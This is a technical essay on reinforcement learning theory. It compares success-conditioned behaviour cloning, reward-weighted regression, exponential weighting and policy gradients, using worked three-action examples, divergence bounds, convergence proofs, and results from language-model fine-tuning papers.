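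Russo illustrates the geometry with a behaviour policy that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The distances from this policy to some possible new policies are as follows.

| New policy | χ²(π‖β) | KL(π‖β), as in MDPO | KL(β‖π), as in TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Always the first action | 1.04 | 0.71 | infinite |
| Always the third action | 49 | 3.91 | infinite |

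By the χ² measure, dropping two actions in favour of a common one is a smaller change than raising the rare action's probability to 0.20. By both KL measures, it is a larger change. Always taking the rare action is 47 times as large a change as always taking the first action by χ², and between five and six times as large by the MDPO measure.

Russo also derives how much probability a rare action can receive under a fixed budget ε. Let its old probability be δ and its new one p. The rare action alone contributes (p − δ)²/δ to the χ² divergence, so

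p ≤ δ + √(εδ),

which shrinks like √δ as δ becomes small. For KL(π‖β), the main term is p log(1/δ), so the largest possible p is roughly ε/log(1/δ), which shrinks far more slowly. With a budget of 0.5 and a one-in-a-million action, the χ² constraint allows a probability of about 0.0007 and the KL constraint about 0.05.

This result assumes a fixed radius, but the radius in success conditioning is the action-influence, which grows when a rare action is much better than the others. If the one-in-a-million action always succeeds and all other actions always fail, the action-influence is nearly a million and conditioning puts all the probability on the rare action in one round. If the other actions succeed half the time, the rare action's probability only doubles. The √δ bound therefore describes the shape of the constraint, but we cannot predict from it alone how much success conditioning will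 change the policy.

KL(π‖β) is never larger than χ²(π‖β), so any policy within a given χ² limit is also within the same KL limit. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this fact in its analysis of language-model training. In the three-action example, the conditioned policy's KL divergence from β is 0.158, about half its χ² divergence of 0.327. The best policy with a KL divergence of 0.158 succeeds 54.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the conditioned policy. When the step is moderate and no action is very rare, it makes little difference whether the limit is set in KL or χ².

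### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume exact conditioning, in which the model reproduces the behaviour policy's true frequencies in every state. They also assume that success is possible from every state, since otherwise the formula divides by zero.

The state must contain everything that the behaviour policy used to choose its actions. Suppose a driver can see whether a short cut is clear, which it is half the time. She takes it when it is clear and always arrives on time. When it is blocked she takes the main road and arrives on time 80% of the time, so her overall success rate is 0.9. The records do not show whether the short cut was clear. In them, the short cut succeeds every time, and conditioning raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.556. But a policy that can't see the road gets through the short cut only half the time. Its success rate is

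0.556 × 0.5 + 0.444 × 0.8 ≈ 0.633,

which is worse than the driver's 0.9 and also slightly worse than the 0.65 that plain behaviour cloning would achieve from the same records. The argument fails because the recorded success rate of the short cut is no longer its action value for a policy without the driver's information.

Including the history in the state solves this problem when the data come from several policies, but the guarantee is then relative to the mixture of those policies. Suppose an expert always takes an action that succeeds 90% of the time, a novice always takes one that succeeds 10% of the time, and each supplies half the data. The mixture succeeds 50% of the time and the conditioned policy 82%. Cloning only the expert's records would give 90%, but this requires knowing which records are the expert's.

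Finally, the theorem assumes a single success event that is fixed in advance and is what one wants to maximise. If the designer counts a trajectory as successful when its return exceeds a threshold, the theorem guarantees a higher chance of exceeding the threshold, but the average return may still fall. Goal-conditioned methods depart further from the assumption because they label each trajectory afterwards with the goal it achieved. Eysenbach and colleagues show that outcome-conditioned cloning can then worsen performance from one round to the next.

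## Is conditioning on success the same as reward-weighted regression?

If reward-weighted regression (RWR) weights each recorded action by the return that followed, and the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then it is equivalent to filtered behaviour cloning, which trains only on the successful records. The two losses differ only by a constant factor, so both methods learn the same policy even when the model is small or the data are scarce.

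Graded rewards, such as money earned or distance walked, don't define a success event to condition on. The exact updates for conditioning on success and reward-weighted regression still agree if one weights by the returns themselves and labels successes in the right way. Many popular methods use exponential weights instead and behave differently.

### Where the method came from

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the "relative payoff procedure", an algorithm Hinton proposed in 1989. They showed that under certain conditions it always increases the mean return, even when it changes the parameters by a large amount in one step. Following a gradient, by contrast, guarantees improvement only if the steps are small enough. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a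 model when some variables are hidden.

Peters and Schaal derived RWR from this work, but only for immediate rewards. Kober and Peters extended the argument to whole trajectories in *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*.

### Reward as the probability of success

EM maximises the probability of an observation, so the first step is to turn the return into a probability. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and imagine that each trajectory τ ends with the toss of a biased coin, which comes up "success" with probability R(τ), the scaled return. If p_π(τ) is the probability that policy π produces τ, the overall probability of success is

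J(π) = Σ_τ p_π(τ) R(τ),

which is also the expected return. In EM's terms, success is the observation and the trajectory behind it is the hidden variable. The task is to find the policy that makes success most likely.

The difficulty is that the data come from the behaviour policy β, not from the new policy π. EM gets round this with a lower bound that needs only β's data. Let q(τ) be the probability that β followed trajectory τ, given that it succeeded:

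q(τ) = p_β(τ) R(τ) / J(β).

If β can produce every trajectory that π can, one can rewrite the new expected return as an average over q:

log J(π) = log J(β) + log Σ_τ q(τ) p_π(τ)/p_β(τ).

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Applying it to the last term gives

log J(π) ≥ log J(β) + Σ_τ q(τ) log( p_π(τ)/p_β(τ) ).

The environment's transition probabilities appear in both p_π and p_β, so they cancel, and the logarithm reduces to the sum of log π(a|s) − log β(a|s) over the steps of the trajectory. Only the first term depends on π, so maximising the bound means maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions, with each trajectory weighted by its return. Ordinary supervised learning can do this weighted imitation.

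The two sides of the inequality are equal when π equals β, so any policy that fits the weighted data better than β does also has a higher expected return than β. This holds even for a network too small to represent the conditioned policy exactly, but it assumes unlimited data.

The bound can be far below the true return. In the three-action example, the conditioned policy maximises the bound at 0.41 × e^0.158 ≈ 0.480, but its true success rate is 0.544. The greedy policy succeeds 80% of the time, but its bound is zero because its loss on the successful records is infinite. So although each round raises the return, the policy that maximises the bound is generally not the one that maximises the return.

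*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to fine-tuning language models. It describes training on correct answers as maximising a lower bound on expected reward. The bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the policy that supplied the answers. The paper omits the bound's constant terms, which does not affect which model maximises it. However, without those terms the bound is never above zero, so it gives no information about the reward.

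Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that a tight bound is not enough to guarantee good results. They examined a variant that weights each answer by the probability the model currently gives it, and proved that this tightens the bound. After training on 10,000 medical questions with this variant, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters averaged 29.2% on three medical tests, compared with 31.4% before fine-tuning and 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model raised the variant's average to 42.0%. On mathematics, with a different model, the variant did well even without the penalty.

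### The exact update

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it. Kober and Peters therefore weight each action by the rewards from that step onwards, which average Q(s,a). In a given state, the objective becomes

Σₐ β(a|s) Q(s,a) log π(a|s).

This is the same problem as fitting a distribution to counts, with β(a|s)Q(s,a) as the count for action a. The best fit is proportional to the counts, which add up to V(s), so

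π_new(a|s) = β(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s).

This is the success-conditioning update. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove the formula for discrete and continuous actions, assuming that all rewards are positive. They also give an interpretation that suits graded rewards, in which an action's new probability is the share of the old policy's expected return that came from that action.

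Leaving out the earlier rewards changes the result of a round. If a trajectory has already earned c when it reaches state s, weighting by the total return gives

β(a|s) (Q(s,a) + c) / (V(s) + c),

which is closer to the old policy. Kober and Peters justify the omission by showing that the earlier rewards average out of the gradient. That is true at the old policy, but as the new policy moves away, the extra terms start pulling it back. The two kinds of weight agree when all the reward comes at the end.

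RWR was slow in practice despite having the right bound. Kober and Peters compared five algorithms on two simulated reaching tasks, and the extended version of RWR did worst, behind even plain policy gradients. Their own algorithm, which they derived from the same bound, did best. The two differed mainly in how they explored. RWR added fresh random noise to the action at every time step, and much of that noise cancelled out over a movement. The new algorithm made the noise depend on the state, which varied the movement in a more structured way. Weighted imitation can only select among the variations in its data, and RWR's noise produced few useful ones.

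### Two ways to turn graded rewards into successes

Russo actually draws a success label for each trajectory. He scales the trajectory's total return to lie between 0 and 1, labels it a success with that probability, and keeps the label fixed. A trajectory with a scaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. Every policy's success rate then equals its expected scaled return, so the guarantees for success conditioning also apply to graded rewards.

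RWR gives the trajectory a weight of 0.7 instead of flipping a coin to decide whether to keep it. If there are 1,000 such trajectories, random labelling keeps about 700, typically give or take 15, while weighting always counts them as 700. The expected loss is the same either way, so with graded returns, RWR is a less noisy way of conditioning on Russo's success labels, provided it weights each action by the total return.

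Eysenbach and colleagues reach RWR from the goal-conditioned side, by inventing two tasks. One is to maximise the reward and the other is to minimise it. With rewards between 0 and 1, they mark each visited state as an achievement of the "maximise" task with probability r(s), and of the "minimise" task otherwise. To label an action, they look ahead a random number of steps, as in goal-conditioned learning, and use the mark on the state they find there. The chance that an action gets the label "maximise" is then Q(s,a), the discounted action value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The training objective, which the model maximises, is the average of

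Q(s,a) log π(a|s,maximise) + (1 − Q(s,a)) log π(a|s,minimise).

The first term is the RWR objective. The second term, like the loss on failures in a success-conditioned model, does not affect the first if the model is fully expressive.

The equivalence with RWR also requires the agent to collect all its data while trying to maximise the reward. If it sometimes tried to minimise the reward, the pooled data would come from a mixture of a good policy and a deliberately bad one. The same kind of mixing causes the problem with several goals.

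The two constructions give slightly different updates when rewards arrive before the end of a trajectory. Russo's label depends on the whole trajectory, so rewards from before the action count, and the update is the cautious one that includes c. Eysenbach and colleagues use only the current and later states, which gives exactly Q/V.

### Exponential weights

Russo describes a large family of algorithms that use exponential weights, including relative entropy policy search (2010), maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO, 2018) and advantage-weighted regression (2019). In its simplest form, their update is

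π_new(a|s) = β(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The designer chooses η, known as the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the policy on the best actions, and a high one leaves it close to β.

This update also solves an optimisation problem, which is to maximise, in each state,

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − η KL(π‖β).

Substituting the formula for π_new turns this expression into η log Z − η KL(π‖π_new), which is largest when π = π_new. Exponential weights therefore correspond to a KL penalty, whereas linear weights correspond to a limit on the χ² divergence.

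In the three-action example with η = 0.2, the weights are e¹, e^2.5 and e⁴, or about 2.7, 12.2 and 54.6. The new policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.085, 0.229 and 0.685, and succeeds about 68.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for linear weights. Most of the difference arises because the exponential policy takes a larger step away from β, with a KL divergence of 0.632 from β compared with 0.158 for the linear policy. Raising η to about 0.44 makes the two divergences equal and removes nearly all of the gain in success rate.

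The figure of 68.0% also depends on knowing Q. If one instead weights each action by the exponential of its recorded reward divided by η = 0.2, a failure gets a weight of e⁰ = 1 and a success gets e⁵ ≈ 148. An action's average weight is then about 1 + 147 × Q, which is linear in Q, and the success rate after one round is only 54.2%. Any other increasing function of the reward also gives an average weight that is linear in Q, because a yes-or-no reward has only two values to transform. No such function can beat simple filtering, which gives failures a weight of zero and reaches 54.4%. Getting from there to 68.0% requires estimating the action values first.

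When rewards are graded and random, weighting actions by the exponential of each recorded reward can make the policy worse. Štrupl and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise 0, so its mean reward is 2/3. If each reward r is turned into a weight of 3ʳ, the first action's weight is always 3, while the second's is 9 a third of the time and otherwise 1. The second action's average weight is therefore 11/3, which is larger than the first's even though its mean reward is lower. Starting from equal probabilities, one round of reweighting lowers the policy's mean reward from 0.833 to 0.817, whereas weighting by the reward itself raises it to 0.867. Taking the exponential of each action's mean reward instead keeps the actions in the right order, with weights of 3 and about 2.08.

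This contradicts Peters and Schaal's claim that a suitable increasing transformation of the reward leaves the optimal solution unchanged. Their robot problem avoids this particular failure because its reward is a fixed function of the state and action. Without randomness in the reward, an increasing transformation cannot change which action is best in a state.

The same issue arises in control as inference, which derives exponential weights from Bayes' rule. In Russo's summary of Levine's 2018 tutorial, the method adds imaginary "optimality" events to the model and conditions on them, which multiplies each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its total reward. In a stochastic environment, a trajectory can gain weight through luck as well as good choices. Practical algorithms hold the environment's transition probabilities fixed and optimise only the policy. This turns the problem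 into reward maximisation with a KL penalty, which requires dynamic programming or repeated policy improvement to solve, whereas success conditioning needs only one application of Bayes' rule to the recorded outcomes.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task with a single choice, neither adding 1 to every reward nor multiplying every reward by 2 changes which action is best. A method that simply maximised reward would be unaffected by either change, but each of the two kinds of weighting is unaffected by only one. The table gives the success rate in the three-action example after one exact round.

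| Update | Original rewards | 1 added to each | Each doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 0.544 | 0.449 | 0.544 |
| Exponential weights, η = 0.2 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.776 |
| Greedy | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Adding 1 changes the action values to 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, and their average to 1.41. The linear update then gives probabilities of 0.426, 0.319 and 0.255, which are close to the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In general, if one adds c to every reward, the success rate rises by

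Var(Q) / (V + c),

where Var(Q) is the variance of the original action values under β, here about 0.055. A large constant makes the actions look almost equally good in proportion, so the policy hardly moves. Štrupl and colleagues note that shifting rewards upwards can slow convergence, and that Dayan and Hinton had already observed this. The cost is in speed, since their convergence theorem still applies to the shifted rewards.

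Adding a constant to the reward has the same effect on success conditioning as a grader who wrongly passes some failures. With 1 added, a success is worth 2 and a failure is worth 1. Dividing by 2 to get probabilities, as in Russo's construction, means that every success is counted as a success, and so is each failure with probability 1/2. A grader who wrongly passed half of all failed attempts would therefore reduce the result of the round from 0.544 to 0.449.

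Subtracting a constant from every reward has the opposite effect. Subtracting 0.2 gives the first action an average weight of zero, which removes it from the new policy and raises the success rate to 0.671. Subtracting more would make that weight negative, and the formula would no longer give valid probabilities. Choosing the best constant requires knowing the lowest action value, which again means estimating Q.

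In longer tasks, it matters how one adds the constant. Štrupl and colleagues work with discounted rewards over an endless sequence of steps, so adding a constant to each reward raises every policy's return by the same amount. In a task that can end early, the constant can change which policy is best. In the grid example from the first section, each move earns a reward of −1 until the walker reaches an exit. Adding 2 to each reward would make them all positive, as the convergence proof requires, but the walker would then do best by never leaving.

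With exponential weights, an added constant does not change the policy, because it multiplies every weight in a state by the same factor, which Z(s) removes. For the same reason, exp(Q/η) and exp(A/η), with A the advantage, give the same policy when it is computed exactly. But the temperature η is in the same units as the reward, so a value that suits rewards in pounds will be a hundred times too small if they are expressed in pence.

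Peters and Schaal dealt with this by making the temperature adaptive. An action's weight falls exponentially with its cost, and after each round the algorithm sets the temperature to the weighted average cost. As the robot improves and its costs fall, the weighting becomes more selective. In a small test problem, this made learning about four times as fast as with a fixed temperature. Doubling all the costs now doubles the temperature, so the weights stay the same. But adding a constant to the costs also raises the temperature, so this version, like linear RWR, depends on where the designer puts zero.

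## When is filtered behaviour cloning a policy gradient?

Filtered behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate successes. If the policy itself produced those successes, the first gradient step points in exactly the direction that raises the success rate fastest, even though the method never estimates how that rate depends on the policy's parameters. If the policy also collects new data after every step, the method is the same as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which Williams published in 1992. The two methods diverge from the second step onwards if filtered behaviour cloning takes many steps on one dataset.

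### The gradient identity

The success rate of a policy with parameters θ is the sum, over all trajectories τ, of the probability of τ times its reward of 1 or 0:

ρ(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ).

The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∇ρ(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ).

The transition probabilities again drop out of the gradient, so ∇log p_θ(τ) is the sum of ∇log π_θ(a|s) over the steps of the trajectory. REINFORCE runs the policy and averages R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) over the resulting trajectories.

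Filtered cloning trains on the successes of a behaviour policy β. Trajectory τ makes up a share p_β(τ)R(τ)/ρ(β) of those successes, so the direction that lowers the imitation loss ℓ fastest is

−∇ℓ(θ) = (1/ρ(β)) Σ_τ p_β(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ).

This sum differs from the previous one only in having p_β where the other has p_θ. At the start of training the policy still equals β, and therefore

−∇ℓ = ∇ρ / ρ,

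which is the identity that Russo proves.

We can check this on the three-action example by giving each action a score and making the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores (the softmax rule most neural networks use). The derivative of the success rate with respect to an action's score is then β(a)(Q(a) − V). The imitation loss falls fastest in the direction π₊(a) − β(a), the conditioned policy minus the current one.

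| Action | Gradient of the success rate | Divided by 0.41 | π₊ − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.105 | −0.256 | 0.244 − 0.5 = −0.256 |
| Second | +0.027 | +0.066 | 0.366 − 0.3 = +0.066 |
| Third | +0.078 | +0.190 | 0.390 − 0.2 = +0.190 |

Dividing by ρ lengthens the step when successes are rare. Here the step is 2.4 times as long as REINFORCE's, and at a success rate of 1% it would be 100 times as long. A smaller step size can cancel this.

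The division matters more when a model trains on many questions at once. Pooling all the correct answers divides the whole gradient by a single number, so it still points in the same direction as the gradient of the average success rate. If every question instead contributes the same number of correct answers, the division uses each question's own success rate. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time then gets fifty times the weight of one that it answers correctly half the time.

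### Frozen data and fresh data

Russo writes filtered cloning as a loop. Each outer iteration freezes the current policy, collects its successes, and takes N gradient steps to imitate them. With N = 1, the loop is REINFORCE, apart from the step size. With a larger N, the policy changes after the first step, but the data still come from the frozen policy. The later steps still lower the imitation loss, but they move the policy towards the frozen policy conditioned on success and no longer follow the gradient of the current policy's success rate.

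The table tracks the success rate of each version on the three-action example, with a step size of 1 and enough data to remove sampling noise.

| Gradient steps | One frozen dataset | Fresh data at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| 2 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 0.525 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 0.541 | 0.700 |
| Limit | 0.544 | 0.800 |

On frozen data, the step is π₊ − π, which shrinks to zero as the policy π approaches π₊. But the success rate can still improve considerably from π₊. The gradient of the success rate with respect to the third action's score, divided by the success rate, is 0.184 there, only slightly below the 0.190 at the start.

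Counting data instead of steps changes the comparison. Suppose each dataset takes 1,000 attempts. After the first 1,000, the frozen version can keep training until it reaches 0.544, while the fresh version has taken one step and reached 0.454. Russo points out that generating and labelling trajectories often takes far more resources than extra gradient steps, which is a good reason to reuse them. A policy-gradient method has to correct old data for the change in the policy. Filtered cloning needs no correction because the old successes are exactly the right sample for its target, though that target is less ambitious than maximising reward.

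### Reweighting old successes

One can also try to follow the policy gradient without collecting new data. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) starts from the lower bound on expected reward that fine-tuning on successes maximises. The bound comes from the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, where x is the new probability of a successful trajectory divided by its old one. The two sides are equal at x = 1, before training changes the policy. If training doubles the trajectory's probability, x is 2 but the right-hand side is only 1.69. If training raises it tenfold, the right-hand side is 3.3. The bound therefore rises by less and less as successful trajectories become more probable.

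To tighten the bound, they weight each successful trajectory by q(τ)/p_β(τ), where q is a distribution the designer chooses. The inequality then applies to p_θ/q, so the bound is tight when the policy equals q. Updating q to follow the policy during training keeps the bound tight.

In the three-action example, the policy after one step has probabilities of 0.408, 0.338 and 0.255. Dividing these by the old probabilities gives weights of 0.815, 1.125 and 1.274. With these weights, the 100, 150 and 160 recorded successes count as 81.5, 168.8 and 203.8, or about 454 in all, which is what 1,000 fresh attempts by the new policy would produce on average. With exact weights and unlimited data, reweighting makes the frozen column of the table match the fresh one.

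Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two arms, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds, and a reference policy that pulls each equally often. Ordinary fine-tuning on the successes learns to pull the better arm two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. The weighted version learns to pull it every time. The extra information it uses is better described as coming from the reference policy, though they describe the weights as recovering it from the discarded failures. The better arm produces twice as many successes, but we can conclude that it is twice as reliable only because we know the policy pulled both arms equally often.

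The weights also vary widely for long trajectories, because each one is a product of the ratios at every step. If training raises the probability of each token in a 1,000-token answer by 1%, the answer's weight grows to about 21,000, and a few such answers can dominate training. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the weights and compute them from a lagged copy of the model, which loosens the bound.

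The tests covered three simulated walking and running tasks, using varied data from an earlier training run. Fine-tuning on the best tenth of the trajectories gave an average score of 57.6. Repeating the best of those trajectories more often raised it to 63.5, and adding importance weights raised it to 67.2. Implicit Q-Learning, a value-based method, averaged 70.9. Most of the gain from importance weights came from one task, and the weights made no difference on data from expert policies.

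### Imitating another model's answers

The gradient identity requires successes sampled from the policy being trained, but language-model developers often fine-tune on answers written by people or by a stronger model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that imitating such an answer through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is equivalent to a policy gradient in which the reward for reproducing the answer is 1/π, where π is the probability that the model currently gives it. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand is therefore treated as if it earned a reward of 1,000. When the model generates its own data, that answer appears only about once in a thousand attempts, so its rarity cancels the larger reward.

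The paper attributes poor generalisation to the 1/π factor and removes the factor by multiplying the loss by π. This variant did very badly on medical questions in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who trace the failure to a feedback loop. Answers that already have a high probability get more weight, which raises their probability further, so the model learns from a shrinking part of the data. Zhu and colleagues limit the loop with a KL penalty. The penalty does not seem to help by itself, since adding it to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the medical average from 33.4% to 31.0%.

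Qin and Springenberg's language-model experiment also used another model's answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces, which they attribute to Google's Gemini. Gemini's probabilities were not available, so they used the starting Qwen model as the reference policy. The weights therefore measure how much training has already raised each trace's probability and don't reflect how often Gemini failed, so the argument from the two-armed example is hard to apply here, whatever the results.

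The results were mixed. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, importance weighting scored 66.7% and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, but forcing the ordinary model to reason for longer raised its score to 63.6%. The two methods were about level on the MATH 500 test. The model card by Qin and Springenberg also reports results on the first AIME paper of 2025, where the weighted model scored 53.3% and the ordinary one 60.0%, a difference of one problem.

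The importance-weighted method may also harm performance outside mathematics. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a separate test in which the method improved AIME scores but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

### What failures add

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a number b, called the baseline, from every reward. Successes then have a weight of 1 − b instead of 1, and failures have a weight of −b instead of 0, so training lowers the probability of the actions that led to failure.

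With fresh data, this does not change the expected gradient. The baseline contributes −b times

Σ_τ p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = ∇ Σ_τ p_θ(τ) = ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities always add up to 1. In the three-action example, a baseline of 0.41 gives successes a weight of 0.59 and failures a weight of −0.41. Over 1,000 attempts, the first action's net weight is 100 × 0.59 − 400 × 0.41 = −105. The other two actions get +27 and +78. These are 1,000 times the gradients in the first table, which came from successes alone.

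In this example, the baseline roughly halves the variance of the gradient estimate from a single attempt. Discarding failures therefore makes learning less steady, although it doesn't change the average gradient when the data are fresh.

On frozen data, the baseline changes the policy that training aims for. The objective, which the model maximises, becomes

Σₐ β(a) (Q(a) − b) log π(a).

Setting b = 0.2 is equivalent to subtracting 0.2 from every reward, which raised the success rate to 0.671 in the earlier case. With b = 0.41, the first action has a negative coefficient, so the objective can rise without limit as that action's probability approaches zero. This is harmless with three actions, because the probability goes to better ones. But a language model has a vast number of possible outputs, and making the recorded wrong answers less likely does little to specify what should replace them.

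Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, sampled 16 answers to each of 7,473 school arithmetic problems from a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. They gave correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. When they applied REINFORCE directly to this fixed dataset, the model improved at first, but then its accuracy collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs did not contain an answer in the required form. Fresh data would have prevented this, because wrong answers disappear from the data once the model stops producing them.

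Filtered cloning avoids the collapse by ignoring failures. With rewards of +1 and −1, it corresponds to a baseline of −1, which turns the rewards into 2 and 0. Le Roux and colleagues prove that on fixed data a baseline c adds −c × KL(β‖π) to the loss. A negative baseline therefore holds the policy close to the data, and a positive one drives it away. Filtering makes training stable but limits how far the policy can improve before it needs new data.

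TOPR gives successes their full weight, as in filtered cloning, but multiplies the weight of each failure by π/β, capped at 1, so the push against a wrong answer fades as the model stops producing it. This objective provably cannot grow without limit. On the arithmetic problems, training on the successes alone was stable but ended at a substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. The difference came largely from questions that the model had rarely or never answered correctly, where there are few successes to imitate and many failures to learn from.

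It is less clear how much the failures should count. If the baseline equals the success rate, successes and failures carry the same total weight. In the three-action example, 410 successes × 0.59 and 590 failures × 0.41 both equal about 242. Le Roux and colleagues got the best accuracy when successes carried 10–20% of the total weight, and clearly worse accuracy when they carried more than 50%. In the example, a 15% share would need a baseline of about 0.80, nearly twice the success rate. Their result conflicts with the common advice to use the average reward as the baseline, but it comes from one algorithm and two mathematics datasets.

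A baseline changes the expected gradient when the data contain no failures to balance it. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains on correct demonstrations and uses the model's current success rate on each question as the baseline, so a demonstration gets a weight of one minus that rate. This weighting shifts training from questions the model has mastered to those it still gets wrong.

### Rejection sampling and online reinforcement learning

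In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers train a language model on its own correct answers after a checker rejects the wrong ones. Russo describes it as a core part of the later training of models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. Developers usually take many gradient steps on each batch of accepted answers, so each round is closer to the frozen column of the table than to the fresh one.

The best-known online alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It also samples a group of answers to each question, but it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO amounts to weighted supervised learning on the successes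 and failures. The derivation drops GRPO's KL penalty and assumes the policy has not moved far enough to trigger GRPO's limits on each update.

The algebra is sound, but the title overstates what it shows. Russo's identity equally supports the conclusion that rejection sampling is reinforcement learning. Unlike rejection sampling, GRPO uses failures, and it usually refreshes its data far more often. Both differences affect the result of training.

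The multi-round experiments by Le Roux and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of training on failures, because all the versions they compare resample between rounds. TOPR improved faster than training on successes alone. On the arithmetic problems, keeping only one correct answer per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones raised TOPR's accuracy further, from 75.4% to 79.6%. This was less effective in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, when the model had few correct answers.

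The most relevant work on the effect of fresh data is *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026), which examines why online fine-tuning tends to beat offline fine-tuning on the same human preference data. Swamy et al. find most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Under this explanation, the online method first learns a simple judge from the data and then searches only among policies that are optimal for such a judge, which takes less data than learning to write good answers directly. Their judge is a learned reward model, whereas rejection sampling on mathematics problems typically starts with a reliable checker. But rejection sampling also applies its checker to new answers in every round, so if this explanation is right, rejection sampling should share part of the online advantage, and a larger part when the developer collects new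 batches more often.

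## Does repeating the process reach the reward-maximising policy?

Repeating the process reaches the reward-maximising policy for a single fixed objective, provided that each round is exact, the current policy collects new data every round, and the first policy sometimes takes the right actions. No round lowers the success rate, but that guarantee alone doesn't rule out the rate levelling off below its maximum. Štrupl and colleagues ruled this out for reward-weighted regression in 2021. Russo later left the question open for success conditioning, where he feared that progress could stall because nothing forces the policy to explore. Brun and Sun have since proved that success conditioning also reaches the maximum. Both proofs concern the same update, β(a|s)Q(s,a)/V(s), under different assumptions. Neither covers a policy trained for many goals at once, where further rounds can make the policy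 worse.

### Repeating the three-action example

When there is only one choice to make, the action values stay the same in every round. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its value Q(a) and rescales, so after k rounds the probabilities are proportional to β(a)Q(a)ᵏ.

| Rounds | First action | Second action | Third action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.410 |
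| 1 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.544 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.336 | 0.574 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0.873 | 0.761 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 0.796 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.800 |

The second action succeeds half the time, which is above the original average of 0.41 but below the new average of 0.544, so its probability rises in the first round and falls in every later one. As the average rises, fewer actions stay above it, until only the best one does. The ratio of the third action's probability to the second's grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 per round, and in the later rounds the gap between the average and 0.8 shrinks by nearly the same factor.

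### Why the process cannot level off early

In longer tasks, the action values change as the policy improves. Write Qⱼ and Vⱼ for the values of the policy after j rounds. Brun and Sun multiply the updates together to get a closed form:

π_k(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × [Q₀(s,a)/V₀(s)] × [Q₁(s,a)/V₁(s)] × … × [Q_{k−1}(s,a)/V_{k−1}(s)].

An action's probability therefore depends on the product of its values from all past rounds, including early rounds when the choices that followed it were still poor.

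Convergence follows from this formula and the fact that a probability can't exceed 1. The values never fall from one round to the next and they have an upper limit, so they must settle down. Suppose that, once they have settled, some action in state s is still 1% better than the policy's average there. Every further round would then multiply its probability by about 1.01, and the product would eventually pass 1. So no action that the first policy sometimes took can stay better than average, and in the limit

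V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a),

where the maximum runs over the actions in the first policy's support. This is Bellman's optimality equation, restricted to those actions. Its only solution is the value of the best policy that uses them, so the process must converge to that value.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, non-negative rewards, and a positive initial value in every state where the task is still running. It also assumes that every policy's values are finite and that the equations defining them have a single solution, which excludes tasks where an agent can loop forever collecting undiscounted reward. Discounting is optional, so the result applies directly to a game or a written answer that is rewarded only at the end.

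Štrupl and colleagues assume a positive reward at every step, a discount factor below 1, and a first policy that gives every action a positive probability. A task that gives reward only at the end fails the first condition unless the designer adds a constant to the rewards. Their proof covers continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and torques, provided these lie in closed, bounded ranges and rewards and transitions vary continuously with them.

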